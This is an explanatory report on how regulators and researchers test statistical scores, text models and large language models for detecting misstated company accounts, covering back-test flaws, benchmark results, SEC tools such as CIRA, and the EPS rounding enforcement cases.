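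The correction attributes the fault to a coding error, but Walker objects in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* (2022) that the code was correct and the fault was in the data. Klein reports in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (2023) that the journal's reviewers concluded that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, considers that investigation inadequate. Nobody now disputes that the original result overstated the model's performance.

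The published model's two-year gap was a second problem, separate from the incorrect case numbers. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Walker (2021) found that the SEC publishes enforcement releases an average of four years after the year in question. The model's hits fell from 16 to 13 with a three-year gap and to 8 with a four-year gap. With a four-year gap and the case numbers restored, they fell to 4.

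Walker then tested nine models on filings from 1993 to 2012, with a four-year gap for those that needed retraining. The F-score performed well compared with the machine-learning models. Simply ranking companies by their sales growth over four years also did well, at least among the highest scores. This suggests that much of what the complicated models learned is that companies that grow very fast get caught more often.

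One of the nine scores used Benford's law, a pattern in which far more figures begin with 1 than with 9. Invented figures might break the pattern. However, a 2025 paper by Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, listed in the Benford Online Bibliography, is titled "Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy".

### A test with only the labels known at the time

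Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Financial misstatement detection*, aim to test models under the conditions someone would face when using one in a real year. They criticise earlier tests that used equal numbers of misstated and sound reports, some with only 38 of each, or that mixed years at random, so that a model could train on reports from later years than those it was tested on.

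The dataset contained 32,443 annual reports from 1998 to 2008, of which about 1% were misstated. The researchers trained each model on three years of reports and tested it on the next year, for example training on 2000 to 2002 and testing on 2003. Some models used the financial figures and some used the words of the management's discussion. The researchers also tried two sets of labels, one from enforcement releases and one from restatements.

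The measure, R-precision, suits a reader with limited time. In 2003, for example, 41 of 2,843 reports were misstated according to the restatement labels. R-precision for that year is the share of the 41 highest-scoring reports that were misstated. Picking 41 reports at random would give about 1.4% on average.

In the first round, the models that read text clearly beat those that used figures. The researchers suspected that the text models were recognising companies, because a company's name and products appear in its report every year. They therefore trained a model on company names alone, and it did almost as well as the one that read the text. Knowing which companies have misstated before is useful, but a regulator can get this from a list, which would not identify first-time offenders.

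In the second round, the researchers used restatement dates to find misstatements in the training years that had not yet been corrected at the time of the test, and changed their labels to "sound". For example, a 2002 misstatement that the company corrected in 2005 would not have been known when a model scored 2003 reports. This relabelled almost 40% of the misstated training examples. For a test on 2003, about half of the misstatement labels for 2002 remained, along with 70% of those for 2001 and 80% of those for 2000. The most recent year, which should be the best guide to the next one, lost the largest share.

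Performance fell sharply, and models that read text, models that used figures and models that combined both did similarly badly. Leaving a two-year gap before the test, as Bao and colleagues had done, made the results worse, perhaps because patterns of misstatement change over time.

The researchers used simple methods that predate the current generation of AI, so a stronger model might do better with the same data. But it would still lack some labels, because no model in 2003 could have trained on restatements that companies had yet to make.

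### What a flag is worth

Suppose a regulator oversees 7,400 companies, 1% of which have misstated their accounts. A program catches 60% of the misstated filings and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Misstated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 733 | 777 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 6,593 | 6,623 |
| Total | 74 | 7,326 | 7,400 |

About 44 of the 777 flags are correct, a precision of 5.7%. These assumptions are generous, since the F-score had to flag a fifth of all filings to catch half of the misstated ones. At its strict threshold, it would flag about 380 of these companies, 14 of them correctly.

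The list would still help staff decide what to read. In 777 filings picked at random, staff would expect to find about 8 misstated ones, so the flags make their reading more than five times as productive. A wrong flag wastes a few hours of somebody's time or leads to a letter that an honest company can answer. But staff who read only flagged filings would miss 30 misstated ones, so the list should not be the only basis for choosing reports to read.

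The same list is too inaccurate to justify accusations, because 733 of the 777 companies on it are sound. For half the flags to be correct, the program would have to wrongly flag only 0.6% of sound companies instead of 10%, while still catching 60% of those that misstated their figures. No model in the tests above comes close to that accuracy.

Regulators can be more confident in a flag when evidence from a separate source supports it. Before any flag, the odds that a company has misstated its accounts are 1 to 99. A flag is six times as common among misstated filings as among sound ones (60% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 6 to 99. If a warehouse worker then sends a tip, and such tips are ten times as common at companies with misstated accounts, the odds become 60 to 99, a probability of about 38%. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the flag and the tip are independent. Running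 the M-score after the F-score would add much less, because both use the same receivables and sales growth.

### The frauds nobody caught

The labels in these tests leave out misstatements that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. They compared other companies with the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. Those clients had to find new auditors and attracted extra scrutiny, so more of their existing frauds came to light than usual.

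If the 74 misstated companies in the example are only the third that were detected, another 148 are wrongly counted as sound. If the program flags these at the same 60% rate as the known cases, it catches 89 more, and its true precision is about 17% instead of 5.7%. But frauds may go undetected because they look ordinary. If the program flags the undetected cases only as often as sound filings, its precision is about 8%. A back-test cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, and even 17% is far too low to justify an accusation.

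Detected frauds are also an unrepresentative sample. Dechow and colleagues note that the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence, often where the company has already admitted a mistake. Computer companies made up 20% of the misstating companies but only 11% of all companies. The largest tenth of companies accounted for almost 15% of cases, possibly because analysts and journalists watch them more closely. A model trained on these cases therefore learns partly to predict which companies the SEC will pursue, as well as which ones commit fraud.

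Employees, the media and other industry regulators uncover most frauds, according to 2010 research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that Walker's thesis summarises. Auditors uncover about 10% and the SEC 7%.

Labels also depend on how actively the regulator enforces the rules. Gow notes that Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because enforcement against accounting fraud had weakened from about 2009, leaving more cases undetected. A model trained on the later years would treat the drop in enforcement as a drop in fraud. If a regulator also uses a score to choose its cases, as the SEC's Accounting Quality Model was meant to help it do, the next set of labels will contain more of the kinds of cases that the score already ranks highly.

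### What a back-test can settle

A back-test can fairly compare two models on the same filings and labels. It can also expose an inflated claim if the researchers who made it publish their data. Walker could find the fault in the 2020 paper only because the journal required authors to release their code.

A back-test cannot show how companies behave once they know the formula. The weights of both scores are public, so Selby's finance chief can calculate the company's F-score before filing and lower it by spreading the invented sale across several items. Dechow and colleagues suggest that companies may want to avoid the characteristics the study identified, since an enforcement case is so costly. The filings in these tests date from 2012 or earlier, and the companies that made the oldest ones did not know of either score.

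A back-test also cannot count the frauds that both the model and everyone else missed. A regulator could estimate that number better by giving staff a mix of flagged filings and others picked at random, without telling them which were which. Comparing what staff found in the two groups would show how much the flags help, and the random filings would give an estimate of how much the program misses. The SEC could start from its routine reviews, which cover every company, flagged or not. Its staff would still find only what a careful reader can find in a filing, which in Selby's case might be nothing.

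## Tests of programs that read the text of filings

Selby's figures match Norwick's, but Selby's annual report also contains tens of thousands of words, many of them neither audited nor tagged. Researchers have tried three kinds of program on this text, which count words from a list, measure how much of a report covers each subject, or pass the text to a large language model with a question.

### Counting words

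To count words, the program finds how many of a report's words are on a list and divides by the total. If 652 of the 40,000 words in Norwick's report are on a list of negative words, the report scores 1.63 per 100. That is also the average for a set of company filings described in Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*.

The result depends heavily on the word list. Earlier studies took their lists from a general Harvard dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, compared that dictionary with US annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-fourths of its "negative" words are not normally negative in finance. Every company has liabilities, for example, so the word doesn't show how the business is doing. They wrote a new negative list and five others, and linked the lists to share returns, fraud and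 weak internal controls, among other things. According to Crowley and Wong, these lists have become the most widely used for financial documents.

Even a good word list ignores what a sentence means. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company reporting a loss of 320 lakh (32 million) rupees. The sentence is negative, but it only reports a fact. An honest company in a bad year will score worse than Selby, which describes its invented sales in positive language. Some companies also now replace listed words with synonyms.

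A program can instead learn its own word list from filings already labelled as misstated or sound. Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, cite a 2015 study by Purda and Skillicorn in which such a list did better than both ready-made lists and models that used figures. But a program that learns from whole reports may only learn which companies have misstated their filings, as the earlier test with company names showed.

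### Measuring topics

A topic model finds topics in thousands of reports. The user chooses how many topics to find but does not specify what they are. The model treats each report as a mixture of topics, each of which uses some words more than others, and looks for the topics that best explain which words appear together. "Covenant" and "lender" often occur in the same reports, so they probably end up in the same topic. The output is a list of weighted words for each topic, and a person has to name the topic.

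To measure a new report, the program multiplies each word's count by the word's weight in each topic. Here is a simplified version for Norwick, with made-up weights.

| Word | Times in report | Weight in "rising income" | Weight in "borrowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| increased | 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| compared | 40 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| covenant | 5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| lender | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum of count × weight | | 4.1 | 1.4 |

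Norwick's report is therefore 4.1 / 5.5, or about 75%, "rising income" and 25% "borrowing".

Brown and colleagues tested whether the topics discussed in annual reports helped to predict misreporting, using 131,528 reports filed between 1994 and 2012. They identified 31 topics in each five-year window, measured each topic's share of the following year's reports and adjusted for the company's industry. After matching the reports with financial data, they had 37,806 company-years, of which they counted 505 as misreported based on enforcement releases. They repeated the test with labels from restatements and with labels from amended annual reports, keeping only cases that looked intentional.

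They compared the topics with an expanded set of F-score variables and with 20 measures of writing style, such as sentence length and readability. The style measures gave conflicting signals. Among the amended reports, the misreported filings were harder to read than the others by one readability index and easier by another.

The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen misreported filing above a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the enforcement labels, the AUC was 0.708 for the financial variables, 0.680 for the topics and 0.649 for the style measures. Adding the topics to the financial variables raised the AUC modestly, to 0.742.

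The paper's headline figure is larger. It reports that topics improve detection by as much as 59% among the filings in the top 5% of scores each year. The table gives the number of misreported filings the models caught in that group, first for all companies and then excluding companies that already had a case in the five training years.

| Labels | Companies included | Misreported filings | Caught with financial variables and style | Caught with topics added |
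|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement releases | All | 419 | 70 | 96 |
| Enforcement releases | No recent case | 134 | 26 | 24 |
| Restatements | All | 234 | 17 | 24 |
| Restatements | No recent case | 92 | 6 | 6 |
| Amended reports | All | 648 | 98 | 105 |
| Amended reports | No recent case | 518 | 74 | 79 |

Going from 70 to 96 is a gain of 37%. The 59% comes from averaging the yearly catch rates, which gives 2010, with ten misreported filings, as much weight as 2003, with 60.

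The gain also mostly disappears for companies without a recent case. Brown and colleagues read this more favorably, because topics still help when added to the financial variables alone (26 caught instead of 23). They also say that the repeat offenders had separate, unrelated cases, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of the jeweler Zale. A single enforcement release covered Zale's misuse of advertising costs from 2004 to 2009. If the model trained on Zale's early years and then flagged the later ones, the Delphi problem applies here too.

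The enforcement test also relied on a favorable assumption about timing. The dataset did not include release dates, so the researchers assumed that every case was public by the end of the training window. For the other two sets of labels, they used only cases that were public by then, and the topics added just seven filings for each set.

The top 5% amounts to about 1,490 filings over the test years. With topics included, about 6.4% of these flags were correct according to the enforcement labels, compared with 4.7% without. This is somewhat better, but there are still more than 14 false flags for each true one.

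Enron's filings show how hard it would be to explain such a flag. The full model ranked the company's 1999 filing above 93% of that year's filings, partly because Enron devoted a larger share of the report to rising income than about 98% of its industry did. The next year's filing ranked higher still, and the same topic contributed most to the score, but Enron had written less about it than almost any of its peers. Brown and colleagues suggest that executives were drawing attention away from the manipulated earnings. That may be right, but SEC staff would struggle to explain in a comment letter why both a lot and very little of a topic can count against a company.

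### Asking a language model

The user gives a large language model a passage and a question in plain English, and the model returns an answer with a reason. This requires no word list and no training on past frauds.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested eight models on cases from SEC enforcement releases, covering 84 companies. There were three tasks.

| Task | What the model saw | Cases | GPT-5.5 | Best model |
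|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is management's explanation of the profit correct? | The explanation, with original and restated figures | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Is this passage misleading? | The passage alone | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% |
| What kind of fraud was it? | A description of the misconduct | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% |

On the second task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised about 12 of the 294 misleading passages. The best model, a version of Alibaba's open Qwen that reasons before it answers, recognised about 72.

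All 294 passages were misleading, because the researchers drew them from proven cases. A program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Qwen may have been better than GPT-5.5 at detecting deception, or it may just have labelled passages misleading more readily. The first task, on which scores were near perfect, has the same flaw, since all 34 explanations were wrong. It also gave the models the restated figures, which a regulator does not have when a filing arrives. The third task is a fairer test because it has several possible answers, but it starts from a description of misconduct that someone has already uncovered.

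The 4% is also less damning than it looks. In one passage, Tribune, a newspaper publisher, reported that its revenue rose by 2%, or $131 million, in 2002, but left out that two of its newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. DeepSeek's model answered that the passage was not misleading, and nothing in the passage showed that it was. An experienced accountant given only that passage would probably have done no better.

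Liu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether the claims in a passage look false, but not whether it omits something. In one case, GPT-5.5 cleared a passage partly because the company admitted to growing more slowly than its market, which the model treated as a sign of balance. This is a weakness, since a dishonest company can easily include a modest admission. Some correct answers were lucky. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both flagged a bank's passage because it gave total assets of $62 million and loans of $332 million, which cannot both be right, but the actual fraud was hidden loan losses.

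### Tests with honest filings

Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) built *EDINET-Bench* from reports filed on EDINET, the Japanese counterpart of EDGAR. They collected 6,712 amended annual reports, had a language model read the stated reasons for each amendment, and reviewed by hand the 668 that it classed as fraud. For comparison, they added reports from randomly chosen companies with no fraud-related amendment. The test set had 122 fraudulent reports and 102 others, and no company appeared in both the training and test sets.

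The language models received no training on these cases. The simpler statistical programs learned from 865 other reports.

| Program | AUC with financial summary only | AUC with all figures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted formula like the F-score) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

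The best language model slightly outperformed the weighted formula's best result and slightly trailed the random forest. Text helped most of the language models, although some of what they drew from it was superficial. In some cases a model's stated reason for trusting the accounts was the auditor's good reputation. The formula also had a crude bias toward classifying large companies as honest.

A language model's training data may also have included accounts of a scandal, in which case the model would be recalling the answer. To check this, Sugiura and colleagues gave seven models the figures without company names and asked them to identify the company. None was right more than 5% of the time. Performance was also no better on older reports, which were more likely to be in the training data. This is good evidence that the models could not identify the companies from the figures alone. But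 the naming test left out the text, which makes a company easiest to recognise and which produced the language models' largest gains.

More than half of the reports in the test set were fraudulent. A model of roughly this quality might catch 60% of frauds and wrongly flag 25% of sound reports. On the test set, 74% of its flags would then be correct, but if only 1% of filings were fraudulent, about 2.4% would be.

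*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested newer models on accounts from 43 large US companies, using 43 sound sets of accounts and 62 sets with one planted numerical error each. It gave 14 models a checklist of relationships to verify and asked whether each set was consistent. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, wrongly flagged all 43 sound sets as inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, flagged none of the sound sets and found all 62 errors. The errors were easier to find because some had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded those numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors.

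GPT-5.5 flagged 4% of the misleading passages in one test and 100% of the sound accounts in the other. Much of the difference comes from the questions it was given. Liu and colleagues showed it fragments that contained nothing visibly wrong, while Panda's checklist prompted it to add up accounts that were missing some lines. For instance, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory came to $18.2 billion, against total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out the other items, but GPT-4.1 treated the gap as an error. Panda used one prompt for the comparison, so a better one might remove many of the false alarms. A regulator would still have to test its own prompt on honest filings, and again each time it changed the model.

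None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. *ReguSim* (2026) tested Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra, but on simulated trading records. A logistic regression beat the language models by 18 to 29 points on a score that combines precision and recall. This is little evidence about annual reports, and the regression probably benefited from training on data from the same simulator. Still, it fits the Japanese result that a simple program with relevant training can match or beat a far more capable one without it.

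### What the text can settle

Programs do better when the documents they read contain the answer. The easiest such task is finding a missing item, such as a required section. A language model can also check whether a section, such as the one on cybersecurity, covers every point the rule requires. Panda cites a 2025 study by Berger and colleagues in which Llama 2, a much older model, was good at detecting non-compliance.

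Finding a changed paragraph is also mostly mechanical. The program matches each paragraph with the most similar one in last year's report and lists the differences. This is useful because US annual reports have become longer and more repetitive, as Dyer and colleagues found in a 2017 study cited in *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). It also cites Brown and Tucker (2011), who used year-to-year changes in the management's discussion to measure how much new information a company gives. If Selby used to record a sale when its pumps were "delivered" and now does so when they are "ready for delivery", the program would list the change, which a person could easily miss in a 40,000-word report.

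Ordinary comparison software is probably better for finding such changes, with a language model to explain them afterwards. Language models are less accurate on questions about change. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test built on SEC filings, Panda reports that accuracy dropped by 18.6% on questions that tracked companies over time.

Contradictions are a little harder to detect, because the program needs information about which statements should agree. Panda also wrote a program with 15 fixed rules, such as one requiring profit to be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. It caught every planted mismatch between two statements and raised no false alarms, but it missed about half of all the planted errors. When Panda extended it to 30 rules, it caught every planted error but also flagged every sound set of accounts, because some of the new rules relied on lines the accounts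 did not show.

A language model could also detect contradictions between a filing's words and its figures. For example, Selby might write that its customers usually pay within 30 days when its accounts imply 73. The discrepancy would be worth raising in a comment letter, but Selby could avoid the question by leaving the sentence out.

Judging whether a true statement misleads is a different kind of task. Suppose Norwick and Selby both write that strong demand for heat pumps drove their growth. For Norwick this is true and fair. It is also true of most of Selby's growth, but it leaves out the $8 million of pumps in the warehouse. No model, however capable, could use this sentence or the figures to tell the two companies apart.

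Giving the program more documents, such as the accounts of Selby's supposed customers, would help. It could then look for a contradiction between two documents, which programs already do well.

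## Regulators' tools in use and the cases they produced

Back-tests show how a score would have ranked old filings. There is less public evidence of how regulators use such rankings, and most of it comes from the SEC, whose officials have described their tools in speeches and credited them with a few cases.

### The Accounting Quality Model

In December 2012 the SEC's chief economist described the Accounting Quality Model, a program the agency was still building (Lewis, 2012, *Risk Modeling at the SEC*). Like the modified Jones model, it starts from accruals, but it also tries to explain their discretionary part using two groups of factors.

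Lewis called one group of factors "risk indicators", signs that managers may be shaping profit. Examples are reporting high profits to shareholders while choosing tax treatments that keep taxable income low, keeping many transactions off the balance sheet, changing auditors and publishing results late. The "risk inducers" are reasons to shape profit, such as losing market share or earning less than competitors. The program estimates how much of a company's accruals these factors account for, and staff can then look at the companies where that amount is largest.

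The model compares each company with others in its industry in the same period. Norwick's slow-paying customers would stand out if it were the only pump maker that started selling to housing developers this year, but not if every pump maker did. The comparison removes many false flags, but companies would also look ordinary if their whole industry stretched the rules in the same way.

Lewis expected several parts of the SEC to use the results, including the staff who review filings, the enforcement division and the people who assess tips. The economists tested the model against past enforcement releases and adjusted it after hearing from staff, but Lewis published no hit rate. He said the SEC had not built a model that could detect fraud ("Far from it"). He also acknowledged that a false flag burdens the company as well as the staff who investigate it.

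### What staff saw

The model soon became part of a larger program, Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA). By 2016 CIRA gave staff more than 230 measures of each company, according to *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?* by Bauguess, the SEC's deputy chief economist. They covered the smoothing of profits from year to year, auditors, tax, managers' actions and ordinary financial ratios.

Enforcement staff saw these measures on a set of dashboards. The slides in *Leveraging Data and Analytics at the SEC to Assess Risk* (Bauguess, 2016) list three uses for the dashboards: comparing one company with its peers, looking into one kind of anomaly, and generating a list of companies for further analysis. Only the last resembles the ranked lists in the back-tests. In the other two, staff already have a company or a problem in mind.

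When a tip arrives, such as the warehouse worker's report about Selby, an investigator can see at once on the dashboard that Selby's customers now take twice as long to pay, while other pump makers' customers don't. Bauguess says that using CIRA this way makes a tip "more immediately actionable", and this is probably its most valuable use.

Journalists nicknamed the original model "Robocop", which SEC officials disliked because it implied that a machine made the decisions. The model's score can't prove any of the things Bauguess says a fraud case must show: that there was a deception, that it was material, that it was connected with buying or selling securities, and that the people responsible knew what they were doing.

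The SEC's economists also applied topic models to the text of filings and trained programs on the results of past examinations and cases. Bauguess (2017) reports in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* that they found companies facing accounting charges had written less than usual about their performance. The economists had less success with an earlier, simpler experiment, in which they counted mentions of credit default swaps, the contracts that helped spread the 2008 financial crisis, to see whether filings could have given a warning. Three banks mentioned the swaps in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came in 2009, after the crisis. An earlier increase would have helped only if somebody had known to search for those words.

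Bauguess gives one performance figure for these programs. In back-tests, a model that reads investment advisers' regulatory filings was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. If 2% of the filings merited a referral, about 10% of the flagged ones would. The model trained on past examinations, so it may partly have learned the examiners' habits. These speeches include no comparable figure for CIRA.

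### What the SEC discloses about its tools today

US agencies now publish lists of their uses of AI. The SEC's website calls AI "super intelligence", and National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* explains that the new name follows an executive order. The SEC reported 60 uses in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, a November 2026 briefing for Congress. Its examples are only distantly related to fraud detection. One program compares the forms people submit to get access to the filing system, and others trace digital-asset transactions or let staff query crypto market data in ordinary language.

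The list also includes tools that search and analyze filings, and one in use since 2015 that aims "to predict entities with certain risk characteristics", according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). The law firm attributes these tools to the SEC's examinations division, which inspects brokers and investment managers, so they are weak evidence of how the agency screens listed companies' annual reports. Several tools based on language models, including one to help examiners analyze their notes, were not yet in use when the SEC compiled the list.

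A tool could be in use at the SEC without appearing on its public list of AI uses. The agency's *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) lets divisions ask to keep a use off the list, and the agency's AI chief then reviews the request with its lawyers. A regulator has an obvious reason to want this for a fraud model, since companies could use the details to avoid it. In December 2024, the official then in charge of AI at the agency confirmed in FedScoop's *Inside the SEC’s AI approach* that staff used machine learning on company filings to assess disclosures and look for risks, but he gave no results.

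The SEC's public position on using model predictions as evidence has barely changed since 2017, when Bauguess said that a model's prediction should not be the sole basis of an enforcement action. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said much the same in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*.

### Why the digit 4 goes missing

The best-documented example of a statistic leading to a set of penalties concerns earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Companies usually round EPS to the nearest cent when they report it. AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number* gives the example of 22.4 cents being rounded to 22 and 22.5 cents to 23.

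Suppose Norwick has 20 million shares. The table shows how much extra profit it would need in a quarter to report one more cent.

| Quarterly profit | Unrounded EPS | Reported EPS | Extra profit needed for one more cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $628,000 | 3.14 cents | 3 cents | $72,000 |
| $688,000 | 3.44 cents | 3 cents | $12,000 |
| $708,000 | 3.54 cents | 4 cents | $192,000 |

In the middle row, Norwick's finance chief could add $12,000 to profit by slightly lowering the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Reported EPS would then round up to the next cent, which would look to investors like $200,000 of additional profit. A company with a 1 in the tenth-of-a-cent place would have to add much more to round up, and a company with a 5 has already rounded up.

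If no company adjusted its earnings, each of the ten digits should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place of earnings per share about 10% of the time. If some companies with a 4 there push it up to a 5, there will be too few 4s. *Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2023) found that this shortage was widespread and that the same companies tended to show it year after year. It was stronger where executives' pay depended more closely on the share price, and where a company expected to break the terms of its loans.

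The researchers worked on the question for more than a decade. Their first version covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily, and a later one covered 951,612 quarterly reports up to 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings*, a blog post by the investment research firm Validea, reports that the digit 4 appeared 8.7% of the time in a more recent version. If so, about 13% of the expected 4s were missing. Luck can't explain a gap that large in a sample of that size.

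Luck is much harder to rule out for a single company. A company that never adjusts anything has a 90% chance of avoiding a 4 in any quarter, so its chance of avoiding one for 40 quarters in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Among 7,400 companies with ten years of reports, about 110 would have no 4s by chance.

If 1% of those companies, or 74, pushed up every 4 they got, a program that flagged every company without a 4 would catch all 74 and wrongly flag about 108 others. About 41% of its flags would be correct, which is far better than any of the scores in the back-tests. But if the 74 companies pushed up only half of their 4s, which is more realistic, only about ten of them would have no 4s, and 8% of the flags would be correct.

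Malenko and colleagues therefore used a company's whole history of missing 4s to measure how aggressively it reports. The measure predicted later restatements, SEC enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits, which is good evidence that the pattern reflects something about how a company is run. The measure can't identify which quarter or accounting entry was wrong.

A program can work out the missing digit by dividing the tagged profit by the tagged number of shares, so a regulator can run the test easily. The SEC's enforcement division set up the EPS Initiative, and by June 2018 it had sent questions to at least ten companies about adjustments that could have raised their reported EPS, according to BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018). The SEC has attributed the resulting cases to data analysis, but has said little about how closely its economists repeated the academic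 study or what pattern is enough to prompt a letter.

### The EPS cases

The SEC announced the first two cases in September 2020 and at least three more by early 2023. All five companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Company | Announced | What the SEC found | Company's penalty | Executives' penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, carpet tiles | September 2020 | Unsupported adjustments that raised profit in several quarters of 2015 and 2016 | $5 million | $115,000 (two people) |
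| Fulton Financial, banking | September 2020 | An allowance against mortgage-servicing rights kept too long, then reversed in a quarter when it added a cent | $1.5 million | None |
| Healthcare Services Group, cleaning and catering | August 2021 | Costs of settling lawsuits recorded too late | $6 million | $60,000 (two people) |
| Rollins, pest control | April 2022 | Unsupported cuts to reserves | $8 million | $100,000 (one person) |
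| Gentex, car mirrors | February 2023 | A cut to the sum set aside for bonuses, made without the required analysis | $4 million | $75,000 (one person) |

The companies' penalties total $24.5 million, which is small compared with the sums in the best-known accounting frauds. Each case concerned an estimate, such as what the company would pay in bonuses or what a lawsuit would cost. Accounting rules allow a company to change an estimate when it has a reason. The SEC objected that these companies had no adequate reason, or no record of one, and that the changes helped them meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts.

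A digit count could not show whether Norwick's $12,000 entry was justified, so investigators would need to find the entry, learn who ordered it and when, and ask what supported it. If a customer in difficulty had just paid its bill, the entry would be correct, even if its timing suited the company. If the finance chief ordered it after seeing a draft with 3.44 cents and nobody had looked at the customers' accounts, Norwick would risk enforcement action.

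They would also have to show that such a small sum was material. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, a misstatement can be material despite its size if, for instance, it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations. The $12,000 is under 2% of Norwick's quarterly profit, but it might determine whether the company met its forecast.

The SEC brought lesser charges than deliberate fraud in these cases, so it didn't have to prove intent. The rules on accurate reporting, proper books and internal controls don't require it, and the fraud provisions used against Interface require only negligence. A statistic that points to weak bookkeeping suits charges like these. It would be much less use against Selby, whose $8 million of invented sales changed its profit by far more than a fraction of a cent per share and left the last digit more or less random.

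Settlement also means that no court tested the evidence. A company with a fair defense might reasonably pay a few million dollars to avoid years of litigation. The findings may still be right, and they are quite specific about the entries involved, but a settled case is weaker evidence that a tool works than a contested one would be.

### Yorkville, which went to court

The SEC fared badly in a contested case against Yorkville Advisors, a New Jersey hedge fund manager, and two of its executives. It sued them in October 2012, alleging that they had overstated the value of the funds' investments to attract money and charge higher fees. The SEC said a data-driven search of hedge fund returns had drawn its attention to the firm. Two months after the suit, Lewis described a model of this kind in his speech and said it had already led to a number of successful cases.

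A search like this looks for returns that seem too good or too steady. But many hedge funds hold investments that seldom trade, so the manager has to estimate their value. Yorkville's funds held debt and preferred shares issued by small companies. If a manager updates the estimates only occasionally, the fund's returns look smooth because the ups and downs in between never appear. Returns also look smooth when a dishonest manager hides losses. The program correctly reports that the pattern is unusual in both cases, just as it correctly reports that Norwick and Selby both have slow-paying customers.

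In 2018, more than five years after the SEC sued, a federal judge in New York granted the defendants summary judgment on most of the claims, deciding them without a trial. The case ended without a fraud judgment against the firm.

The Yorkville case shows the harm a mistaken accusation can do. The firm spent those years publicly accused of fraud, a much heavier burden than the small loss that Beneish and Vorst estimated for a wrongly suspected company. The case also makes Lewis's list of successes harder to interpret, since in December 2012 Yorkville probably looked like one of them. It doesn't show that the search was useless, because the SEC's lawyers chose to bring the case after they had the firm's documents and testimony.

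The SEC had much more to prove in Yorkville than in the EPS cases. It can show that an accounting entry had no support by searching the company's records. To show that a manager overvalued an asset with no market price, it has to prove what the asset was worth, and an expert on the other side can usually defend a different figure. A tool seems more likely to lead to a solid case when it flags a problem that can be checked against documents.

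### Tools in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi) already gets most of its trading cases from alerts that its own AI models generate. Its investigations of companies still depend largely on complaints, but it has assigned a team to build a similar model for corporate filings to find misstatements in quarterly results, according to Rediff's *Sebi to widen AI surveillance net to detect financial misstatements* (2026). Sebi is roughly where the SEC was when Lewis gave his speech, though far better software is now available.

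Sebi did this in a sensible sequence. An exchange records every order and trade whether or not the trader is honest, so a program that searches trading data works from a nearly complete record. But a company writes its own quarterly results, so a program that reads them has only what the company chose to include.

Sebi has two tools in use that are closer to disclosure monitoring. One, R(AI)DAR, reviews asset managers' advertisements for misleading claims. This is easier than checking accounts, because Sebi can compare an advertisement with its rules on what advertisements may contain, and much of the evidence is in the advertisement itself.

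The other, InfoMerge, helps staff after an investigation has begun. It collects data, looks for suspicious patterns in trading logs and customer identity records, maps connections between suspects, and drafts summaries, case notes and summonses. Sebi uses it on insider trading and market fraud, and its annual report describes large savings in time. Rediff gives no figures for these savings or for how often R(AI)DAR is right. A wrong flag from a screening tool wastes an investigator's time, but a mistake in a drafted summons reaches the recipient unless somebody checks the draft.

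### Who uncovers fraud

Until about 2012, the SEC's enforcement division got most of its investigations from others. *Increased Use of Big Data in SEC Enforcement* (2017), by the law firm Willkie, credits CIRA and similar tools with letting the division start more of its own, but gives no count. The best baseline for regulators is a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which examined who brought to light each of 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004.

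| Who | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

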